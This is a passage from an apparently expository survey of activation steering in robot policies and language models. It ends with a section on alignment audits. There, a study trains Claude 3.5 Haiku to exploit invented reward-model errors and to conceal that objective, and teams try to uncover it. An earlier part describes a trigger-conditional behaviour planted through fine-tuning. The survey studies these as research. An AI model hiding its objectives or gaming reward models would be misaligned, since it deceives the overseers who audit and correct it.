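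P(failure) = σ(w·x + b),

where x is an activation vector and σ converts any number into a probability. The weights w form a direction in activation space, and this direction is the steering vector.

The action expert has 18 layers, with a separate activation vector for each action in the planned movement. Lei and colleagues train a classifier for every layer and action. In each layer, they steer only the action for which the classifier best distinguishes failure from success on runs it has not seen. During the last denoising step, they replace the activation vector r with

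r + s·α·(‖r‖/‖w‖)·w,

where s is +1 or −1 and α is the strength. If r has length 50 and α is 0.1, the added vector has length 5.

The steering experiments used 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with unfamiliar backgrounds and object positions. Steering with the classifier's direction raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2% and improved 12 tasks. A random direction left the average at 44.0%, so disturbing the network is not enough to improve success. The choice of action to steer also mattered. The average was 57.3% with a random action in each layer and 52.7% with the action whose classifier was worst. Subtracting the average activations of failed runs from those of successful runs gives another vector. This vector reached 62.6% and beat the classifier's direction on five tasks, so more than one vector can work.

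On a real robot in visually altered surroundings, steering raised successes from 12 to 22 out of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a computer's motherboard, and from 6 to 16 out of 50 at pulling out a USB connector. The combined success rate rose from 18% to 38%, an increase of more than three times its standard error. Lei and colleagues also adapted the method to Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, whose average success rate on eight simulated tasks rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

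Lei and colleagues chose by trial whether to add or subtract w, which points towards failure. In seven of the 12 tasks that improved, they subtracted it. In the other five, and in both real-robot tasks, success rose when they added it, which pushes the activations towards what the classifier labels as failure. A direction that predicts failure therefore does not indicate whether to add or subtract it. Lei and colleagues suggest that w may represent some quantity that success requires in the right amount, so that some tasks need more of it and others less.

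A vector from one version of a task may help in another version, but it may also fail. In a task where the robot puts a bowl on a plate, Lei and colleagues took the vector from runs with a changed background and used it in runs with changed object positions. Success rose from 62% to 86%, although the vector from the changed-position runs themselves had not helped. The robot's usual mistake in both versions was an inaccurate grasp. In a task where the robot puts alphabet soup in a basket, a transferred vector lowered success to 46%, from about 59% without steering. The robot had confused the soup with butter in one version and with salad dressing in the other. The vectors seem to correct particular mistakes, so an engineer would need to know how a policy fails before reusing one.

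RoboIRS needs much less data than LoRN. Besides the 20 or so recorded runs, Lei and colleagues tried five strengths for each task, with 20 runs at each. LoRN requires a reward and more practice, about 200,000 simulated steps with DreamZero-14B, but it doesn't require access to the policy's activations. The two sets of success rates come from different policies and tasks, so they do not show which method is more effective.

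### What reinforcement learning changes inside a policy

Steering vectors can also come from a copy of the policy that has improved through training. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) compared VLAs before and after reinforcement learning in simulation. The densest changes were in the timestep modules, parts of the action expert whose only input is the current denoising step.

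Oh and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the change in each weight matrix, measured by the sum of squares. In π0.5's timestep modules, the changes from reinforcement learning required 6 to 30 directions, compared with 250 to 650 for training on demonstrations. This is probably because reinforcement learning uses only the few denoising steps that occur when the robot acts, so the modules have to learn only a few new responses. Training on demonstrations with the same few steps also changed the weights along few directions.

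Hybrids of the original and trained policies were built to test whether these changes produce the improvement. On the ManiSkill benchmark, reinforcement learning had raised π0.5's success rate from 42.2% to 89.1%. The original policy with the trained timestep modules swapped in reached 87.5%, while the trained policy with the original timestep modules reached 49.4%. The pattern did not hold for GR00T N1.5, another VLA, where training had raised success from 54.4% to 90.3% but neither hybrid got above 62%.

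One output of the timestep modules is a shift vector, which the network adds to the activations. Subtracting the original shift vectors from the trained ones gives a fixed steering vector for each place in the network and each denoising step. Oh and colleagues multiplied all these vectors by a coefficient α and added them to the original π0.5. These are the success rates in percent:

| LIBERO suite | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | After reinforcement learning |
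|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 82.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 93.6 |
| Object | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Spatial | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |

The percentage of the gain recovered is

100 × (best steered result − original) / (result after reinforcement learning − original).

On Spatial, training raised the score from 85.0 to 96.6, a gain of 11.6 points. The best steering raised it to 92.0, a gain of 7.0 points, so steering recovered 60.3% of the gain from training. The same calculation gives 50.0% for Goal and 89.5% for Object.

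The figure for Object is sensitive to small changes because training added only 3.8 points there. If the best steered result had been one point lower, the recovery would have been 63%. The percentages also use the best of four coefficients for each suite. With α = 1, which adds exactly the change that training made to the shift vectors, the recovery on Goal is only 15%. Too large a coefficient lowers the success rate, which on Goal at α = 2 was almost ten points below that of the original policy.

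This is evidence that the shifts cause part of the improvement. The method doesn't save the work of training, since calculating the vectors requires the trained copy. The experiment also gives another example of the problem with signs. Oh and colleagues measured how far the original policy's activations extended along each shift direction. At nearly half of the places and steps, a larger value was associated with failure, yet adding the shifts everywhere raised success.

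### Correcting the push during a task

The shifts learned through reinforcement learning stay the same throughout a task, which works because training has fitted them to the whole task. A constant shift designed by hand can easily go wrong. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated arm move higher or faster without making it fail its tasks. Their main policy was OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens, like a language model.

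Babu and colleagues first had to find suitable neurons. Each neuron in OpenVLA's MLP blocks contributes a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. Passing this vector directly to the output stage shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers looked for neurons whose words resemble "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", removed by hand those with unrelated meanings, and kept ten. An earlier method sets such neurons to a constant value throughout the task.

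A constant push causes problems because different stages of a task need different movements. To put a mug in a microwave, the arm has to lift the mug high enough to clear the edge and then keep it below the top of the opening. In one example, a constant push raised the mug too far and it hit the top of the microwave. Speed is even harder to steer, because OpenVLA computes each action from the current observation alone and has no information about how fast the arm has been moving.

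Babu and colleagues therefore measure the error e, the target height or speed minus the current one, and recalculate the neurons' value at every step:

αₜ = 4·eₜ + 0.5·(sum of errors so far) + 1·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁).

This is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. The first term responds to the present error, the second builds up if the error persists, and the third dampens sudden changes. If the arm is 0.5 m too low at the first step and 0.4 m too low at the second, the value at the second step is 1.6 + 0.45 − 0.1 = 1.95. The controller limits the value to between 0 and 20. A second version replaces the formula with a small network, which learns a separate value for each neuron through reinforcement learning. Its reward depends both on the height or speed and on success at the task.

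Averaged over four LIBERO suites, the success rates were:

| Steering | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Constant 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Constant 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| Constant 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

Feedback avoids the damage of a strong constant push, but on LIBERO it also steered the arm very little. With the PID controller, the arm's average height stayed within half a centimetre of the unsteered height in every suite, and its average speed changed by at most about half a centimetre per second. Grasping near the table lowers the average height, so Babu and colleagues also measured how far and how long the arm stayed above a threshold height. This measure increased by only 1–2%. Even the constant push of 20 lowered the average height in all four suites, possibly because the ten neurons cover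 opposite directions, including up and down, and the push sets them all to the same value.

The results on another simulated benchmark, with pick-and-place tasks, are more convincing. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A constant push of 20 raised the speed further, to 25.2 cm/s, but success dropped to 14.9%. However, Babu and colleagues train a new controller for each task and reward it for succeeding, so its higher success rate may come from this extra training, which the original policy did not have, rather than from better control of speed.

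### Whether steered policies succeed in the same way

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compares seven unsteered policies in simulation by how the robot and the objects moved, as well as by how often the robot succeeded. On LIBERO, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.0% of runs and π0.5 in 96.6%. But π0.5 moved the objects it was supposed to leave alone about 40 times as far as Cosmos Policy did, and it moved the target object away from its goal more than twice as often.

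Smooth movement usually indicates good control, but a robot that barely moves is also smooth, so measures like these also need careful interpretation. On a harder benchmark, π0.5 scored low on sudden changes in movement, but in 53% of its runs it hardly moved and failed.

Mai and colleagues also compared the policies internally by training sparse autoencoders on each policy's activations. They sorted the resulting features into those specific to a few runs, those that respond to the present situation and those that anticipate later states or actions. In LingBot-VA, a world-action model that imagines future images before acting, 53% of the features from the imagined future were anticipatory. In π0.5, the share was about 1% for both visual and action features. The sorting relies on a classifier trained on a small hand-labelled sample. Mai and colleagues describe the links they found between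 features and behaviour only as associations.

Nobody has yet applied this full set of measures to the steered policies described here, so it is not known whether they succeed in the same way as unsteered ones. In a task with a ketchup bottle, Lei and colleagues found that steering moved the activations of some failed runs into regions previously occupied only by successful runs, but the success rate stayed at 84.7%. This suggests that a policy's activations can resemble those of a successful run without the robot succeeding, though the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

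A fair test would compare runs from starting positions where the policy succeeds both with and without steering. Otherwise, the steered successes would include harder starts, and a rougher path might come from the start rather than the steering. Noise steering seems more likely to pass this test, because the network still receives noise of ordinary length and each movement is probably one it would occasionally make anyway. Adding a vector to the activations can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the movements that follow may be new.

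## Steering experiments with language models

The robot experiments mostly compared a steered policy with the same policy without steering. Language models allow a tougher comparison, because users can often get a behaviour by asking for it in the prompt, and developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour. Experiments that edit activations should therefore compare the results with both prompting and fine-tuning.

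### Three ways to put a concept into an answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared all three approaches on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. They studied two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work the concept into its answer. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean,

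3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while a perfect answer that never mentions the concept scores 0.

For prompting, a language model wrote a suitable prompt for each concept. For fine-tuning, the researchers used 72 example answers that contain the concept. One fine-tuning method, LoRA, keeps the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Another, LoReFT, trains a small edit to the activations. The remaining methods add a single vector in one layer:

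- The difference of means is the average activation for answers with the concept minus the average for answers without it.
- A probe's weights can serve as the vector, as in RoboIRS.
- A sparse autoencoder has a vector for each of its features. The researchers used the feature whose label named the concept.
- ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely.

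They chose each vector's strength for each concept using half of the test instructions, and scored it on the other half. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
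| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, mainly because it scored about 1.07 on the larger model. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at the earlier layer, close to prompting's 0.698.

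The methods rank very differently in the two columns. The probe was among the best detectors, but its direction was nearly useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better-matching autoencoder features, detection improved greatly but steering did not improve. A direction that works well for detecting a concept in the activations may therefore work poorly for producing it. One likely reason, as with the probe in the Sokoban network, is that the direction also gives weight to activity that merely accompanies the concept.

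The benchmark somewhat disadvantages autoencoders because the feature labels come from an automatic process that tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. A feature with a wrong label fails the test even if it steers the model well towards something else.

### Autoencoder features with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether the labels were the problem. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and ran them through Gemma-2-9B. For each autoencoder feature, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share best predicted. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site. To steer the model,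 they held the feature's activation at a fixed value chosen separately for each pair.

With these labels, features from several sites scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench (roughly 0.6 for this model). Autoencoder features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on that benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their old labels and got results similar to the original ones, so the improvement comes from the choice of features and labels, not from another change in the set-up.

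However, the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, and the new ones are easier. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the old labels, and LoRA might have too. In addition, a user starts with a concept and needs a vector for it, whereas this method starts with all the features and keeps those that match some tag well. The experiment shows that many features steer towards a recognisable topic, but not that an autoencoder has a good feature for every topic a user might want.

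Prompting still scored higher overall than feature steering, although their ratings for the concept alone were nearly equal. Most of the gap must therefore come from steered answers being less fluent or following the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt also works by changing activations, so researchers can measure its effect and try to copy it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model twice on the same answer, once with a steering instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The size of the difference varied greatly from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with the same strength at every token. With an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter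 the user by agreeing), the difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could continue in different directions, and small at many other tokens.

They therefore replaced the activation vector a at each token with

a + α·λ(a)·z, where λ(a) = max(0, w·a + b).

Here z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and λ sets the strength at this token. If w·a + b is −0.3, steering adds nothing at the token, and if it is 1.2, steering adds 1.2αz. Training adjusts w, b and z until the steered activations are as close as possible to those the prompt produces. One can do this in a single layer or in all layers together.

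These are the AxBench scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Equal push at every token, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Push depends on the token, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Equal push at every token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Push depends on the token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

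The last method beat prompting on both models, which no activation method had done in the original comparison. Most of the improvement over a simple vector came from steering in every layer. Making the steering depend on the token added less than 0.1 in each case, and nothing when steering a single layer of the larger model.

The method also learned from more than the prompt it copies. Its training used 72 example answers per concept, written by a more capable model, while prompting used no examples. Training also requires a steering prompt, so the method adds to the work of writing prompts rather than replacing it.

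Heyman and Vandeputte also tested character traits, using answers that the steered model itself had written. They kept only the answers in which the prompt had worked, so that the method would not copy the prompt's failures. To compare fairly, they adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. On a 0 to 100 scale of trait expression, the all-layer method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 in three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting, so the gap exceeded one point only in the third model. A difference-of-means vector in one layer reached only about 30 at the same coherence.

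### What steering costs

In AxBench, every vector made the model worse at following the instruction as its strength increased. The trade-off also lies behind the better scores of 2026. This is how the judge's average ratings changed when the all-layer method replaced prompting:

| | Concept | Relevance to the instruction | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 |
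| Gemma-2-2B, steering | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 |
| Gemma-2-9B, steering | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 |

On the smaller model, the concept rating rose by 48% and relevance fell by 19%. This trade raises the harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest rating, because the lowest rating for prompting was the concept rating. Someone who cares more about getting the question answered would still choose prompting. On the larger model, relevance fell much less.

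Heyman and Vandeputte also tested instructions about format, such as answering without commas. A program checks whether the answer complies, so only the coherence ratings (0–100, in brackets) depend on a judge. The steering here is the single-layer version, which they trained to make successful answers more likely.

| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% (84.6) | 62.8% (89.1) | 89.8% (82.2) |
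| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% (88.6) | 54.9% (89.5) | 83.2% (84.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% (81.5) | 62.7% (87.6) | 85.5% (75.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% (94.8) | 66.1% (95.5) | 93.1% (94.6) |

Prompting did better than steering in three of the four models, partly because five of the twelve kinds of instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that one vector for the whole kind cannot convey. Without those five, steering beat prompting in two of the models. Using both raised compliance by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone, but coherence fell by up to 6 points. In practice, steering may therefore be more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a substitute for one.

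### Many vectors with the same effect

A vector that makes a model more formal may not be the direction along which the model represents formality. The imitation experiments give one reason for doubt. In one model that Heyman and Vandeputte steered towards sycophancy, the steered activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the original prompt's activations than those from a differently worded prompt were. Yet the two all-layer methods, one with equal pushes and one with token-dependent pushes, learned quite different vectors. Several layers can divide the same total change in many ways. If two layers together have to add (1, 1), one method can add (1, 0) in the first layer and (0, 1) in the second, while another does the reverse. The two methods' vectors are then perpendicular in each layer, even though their totals are the same.

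Restricting the intervention to one layer does not remove the ambiguity. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in that layer's activations changes the model's outputs. Adding αv to the activations changes the outputs by approximately αJv. If n is a vector with Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect on the outputs. Any multiple of n works too, which gives infinitely many steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to conclude that behaviour cannot determine a unique steering vector.

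In network A, the output is h₁ + h₂, so J = (1, 1), and adding the vector v = (0, 1) raises the output by 1. If n = (1, −1), then Jn = 0, so adding v + n = (1, 0) also raises the output by 1, although it is perpendicular to v. Adding v + 2n = (2, −1) has the same effect, although it points partly away from v.

Network A is linear, so the equivalence holds there for every input and every strength. In a nonlinear network it is only local. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ + h₁² instead. At the hidden state (0, 0), J is still (1, 1), but the two vectors separate as soon as we go further away:

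| Hidden state | Strength α | Change in output with v = (0, 1) | Change in output with v + n = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The last row matters most for language models, because every prompt gives a different hidden state and therefore a different J. For v and v + n to be equivalent in general, Jn must be zero for all prompts, and the proof does not show that such an n exists. The maze policy's cheese vector, which worked only when the cheese was in nearly the same place, shows how much a vector's effect can depend on the input. Even for a single prompt, there may be no nonzero n for which Jn is exactly zero. A language model typically has more possible tokens than activations in a layer, so its outputs can in principle respond to every direction, though perhaps very weakly to most. An n that has no effect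 on the outputs may still change the activations of later layers, so a researcher who records those could tell v from v + n.

### Testing whether the vectors are equivalent

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random vector perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to score the trait in texts the model wrote with and without the addition. The difference between the average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The researchers count anything below 0.2 as negligible.

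However, a vector n perpendicular to v need not satisfy Jn = 0. In network A, (1, 0) is perpendicular to v = (0, 1), but adding it doubles the change in output. The random vectors in this test also had length 1, so if v was much longer, adding them hardly changed the intervention.

A further test measured the raw outputs, using added vectors of the same length as v. For formality in Llama, v moved the next-token outputs by a distance of 119, and the added vector moved them by another 64. Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the extra movement was between 0.54 and 1.05 times the movement from v. This extra movement would be close to zero if Jn were zero.

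Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of equal length changes the outputs even more. Ordinary random vectors should do this, because the replacement removes the effect of v and also adds the effect of the random vector. If the two effects are perpendicular, the distance should be √(119² + 64²), or about 135, and they measured 137.

So the added vectors changed what the model was likely to write but mostly left the trait scores alone. The two interventions agree on a measure of behaviour, which is a much weaker standard than producing the same outputs, and even that agreement had exceptions. With 50 random directions per trait, the average difference was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations. In a test with different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute the large values to noisy classifiers.

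They also compared v with a vector from another method, the direction in which the activations vary most. The two vectors were often nearly perpendicular and in one case pointed in partly opposite directions, but their trait scores differed little. This would be strong evidence if both vectors clearly changed the trait, but two vectors with almost no effect would also produce similar scores.

The experiments undermine the claim that a vector is *the* formality direction just because it raises a formality score, but they don't show that most directions have no effect on the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of these ineffective directions from how little the activations normally vary along them, and they acknowledge that they did not check this estimate against J. A model's outputs may change a lot when its activations are pushed in a direction along which they normally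 vary little.

### Fine-tuning as one added vector

Fine-tuning provides better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model learns more from fine-tuning than the examples state. In one task, the model learns the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and can then name the real city. In another, it learns the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and can then describe the function in words. In a third, it learns to pick the risky option in a series of choices, and can then report that it takes risks.

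Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA in a single layer and examined the vector that the trained matrices added to the activations at each token. They compared 20 token positions in a training example with 20 in an unrelated text about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the fine-tuning mostly added one vector, even though it had the form of a general update to the weights.

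To check this, Wang and colleagues extracted the vector and added it to the original model, which reproduced part of the effect. They also trained a single vector from scratch for each task, and it performed as well as LoRA or better on the tasks above. For the cities and functions, they added the trained vector only at the code name.

If "abcdef" stands for division by four, a natural choice for such a vector is the average activation for real mentions of dividing by four minus the activation for "abcdef". This vector works in early layers, but the trained vectors had very little in common with it. Five vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another. Unlike the comparison of trait scores, this one concerns vectors that demonstrably teach the model something. This does not show that they are equivalent, because they could have different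 effects on text unrelated to the task.

For a model that had learned to choose safe options, the vector in layer 22 raised the probability of words for "cautious" and "reduce" in several languages, and also of "clarinet". The vectors for the other tasks had no readable meaning of this kind.

A simple edit can also rely on complicated computation elsewhere in the model. In a variant of the risk task, the model had to choose the risky option only if a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a single vector every time, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new examples. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last position attends to, which lets the trigger affect the output when it is present. When they restored the attention queries of the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. Neither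 this vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

The result does not show that fine-tuning in general amounts to adding a vector. It covers only one model, fine-tuned with LoRA in one layer, a setup with little capacity to learn anything more complicated than a vector. LoRA in all layers did not produce the surprising generalisation on the cities and functions tasks.

### How hard one neuron can push

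A steering vector can also be the fixed vector v that a single neuron contributes, as in OpenVLA. The model adds this vector to the residual stream, the running total of its layers' outputs. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) describes a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the model's output from English to Chinese, and another in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when it should add. Simple automatic checks can confirm both changes.

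Liu proposes a rule for how large the dose t has to be. Later layers rescale the residual stream r + tv to a standard length, so what counts is its direction. If v is perpendicular to r, which is nearly true of most neurons before steering, then the cosine of the angle between r + tv and v is

g/√(1 + g²), with g = t·‖v‖/‖r‖.

For example, if r has length 100 and v has length 2, a dose of 50 gives g = 1 and a cosine of 0.71. Switches like these two happen at a cosine of about 0.3, or g = 0.31, which is a dose of about 16 here. In the Qwen and Llama models, the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense at around g = 1.4 to 1.7, a dose of 70 to 85. Between doses of about 16 and 70, the neuron changes the behaviour and the text remains readable. In the Gemma models, the text breaks down at about g = 0.31, so hardly any doses change the behaviour and keep the text readable. An experimenter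 who uses the same dose for every neuron could therefore wrongly conclude that some neurons only damage the output.

Liu concedes that the basic rule is close to a definition, since it amounts to saying that steering works if the behaviour changes before the text becomes incoherent. Its value depends on predicting that breakdown. For 15 neurons that Liu had set aside, the predicted cosine at breakdown was off by 0.14 on average. For 11 of the 15, Liu correctly predicted whether usable steering was possible at all, but always giving the more common answer would have been correct for ten.

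Neurons that controlled a behaviour at a larger dose often had almost no effect on it at a very small one. This finding is more relevant to the argument about J, because if we looked only at the local effect, we would count these neurons' vectors among those that don't affect the output. The same failure occurs in the second row of the nonlinear example, and here it happens at doses that leave the text readable.

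### Following a curve

All the methods so far move activations in a straight line, which causes problems if the activations for a set of related ideas lie on a curve. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where the state is almost equally far from all seven days. The path has to follow the circle to go through Tuesday and Wednesday.

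Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Other tasks concerned months, letters and people's ages. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) The method has four steps:

1. Record the activations in layer 28 for many questions, reduce them to 64 dimensions, and average those that belong to the same answer.
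2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages.
3. Do the same for the outputs, using the square roots of the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.
4. To steer from one answer to another, replace the activation with successive points along the first curve, and compare the resulting outputs with the second curve.

The Hellinger distance between two output distributions p and q is √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The output curve for weekdays is also a loop. The model puts most of the probability on the correct day and much of the rest on its neighbours, so neighbouring days have similar outputs.

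The correlations in the table compare distances between answers in activation space with distances along the output curve. The last two columns give the total deviation from the output curve during steering. Lower values mean the outputs look more like those the model normally produces.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, following the curve | Deviation, straight line |
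|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues followed the curve, the probability moved steadily from one day to the next. When they followed the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the proper answers. Both methods start and end at the same activations, so measuring only the final answer would not have shown the difference.

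The method has also been extended to surfaces, using a task in which the model learns from a long list of words in its prompt that the words occupy the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface could change the model's horizontal position on the grid while keeping its vertical position nearly constant, and moving along the other coordinate could do the reverse.

They also trained a small network to predict the next video frame of the car that has to climb out of a valley. When they followed the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. When they followed the straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination. The frames are the useful evidence here, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations, so the agreement between the two curves was partly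 built in.

### What the matching curves establish

The steering results give causal evidence that the behavioural and mechanistic descriptions of a model are linked. In behavioural terms, Llama's answers about weekdays form a loop, and in mechanistic terms, its activations do too. Moving the activations around their loop makes the model's answers move through the weekdays in the order of the week.

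Wurgaft and colleagues also tried the reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked how closely those activations followed the activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

This result is consistent with the argument that many different activations can produce the same output, because the search was unlikely to find the others. It covered only the 32 dimensions along which the activations vary most, and the comparison counted only differences in directions that the activation curve uses. Within those limits, searching for activations that reproduce the outputs recovered roughly the natural ones. A search over all directions might well have found very different activations.

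The link is also easier to find at layer 28, where the researchers looked for it. That layer is near the end of a 32-layer model, and its activations are already close to an answer. If the outputs for neighbouring days are similar, it is not very surprising that the activations just before them are similar too.

For the same reason, matching curves in two models would not show that the models share a mechanism. The loop reflects the calendar, and any model that answers these questions well and whose errors fall on neighbouring days will have a loop in its outputs. One model could use a lookup table and another could add angles, as in modular addition, and both could have the same loop in a late layer. Telling them apart would require testing whether interventions on earlier layers transfer from one model to the other. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted separate curves for each network and did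 not transfer interventions between them.

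## What audits find from outside and from inside a model

An auditor has to find a model's faults without being told where to look, whereas researchers who steer a model towards formality or flattery choose the behaviour in advance. The model may quietly favour one country's interests, for example, or invent citations on a single topic. Audits are also hard to evaluate, because an auditor who reports no fault may have missed one.

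Auditing games avoid this problem. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and another team has to find the fault without knowing what it is. The first team knows the right answer, so it can grade the second team's report. To evaluate a tool, researchers compare how often auditors succeed with and without it. If auditors find the fault in 35% of attempts without the tool and in 50% with it, the tool's uplift is 15 percentage points.

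### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. Chatbots like this learn partly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. Before the game, Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

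The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 habits have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this objective.

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain it and list the other habits with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and all three found the small part of the training data that describes the errors, after which they could read the list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. This suggests that access to the data was decisive, but if one team had failed for an unrelated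 reason, there was a one in four chance that it would have been that team.

The fastest team took 90 minutes and needed only one researcher. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features it activated, and found one that responds to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that searching the training documents for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well. The feature may therefore have responded simply to the topic of AI misbehaviour, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that this method can extract a secret from a model.

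The search engine did not work in every case. For example, an auditor who wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette could search the training data for texts similar to the recipe, but would only find other recipes. Nothing in the recipe's text connects it to reward-model errors, yet features about those errors were active alongside the cooking features while the model wrote it. The researchers switched those features on and off and found that they were partly responsible for the chocolate.

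### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

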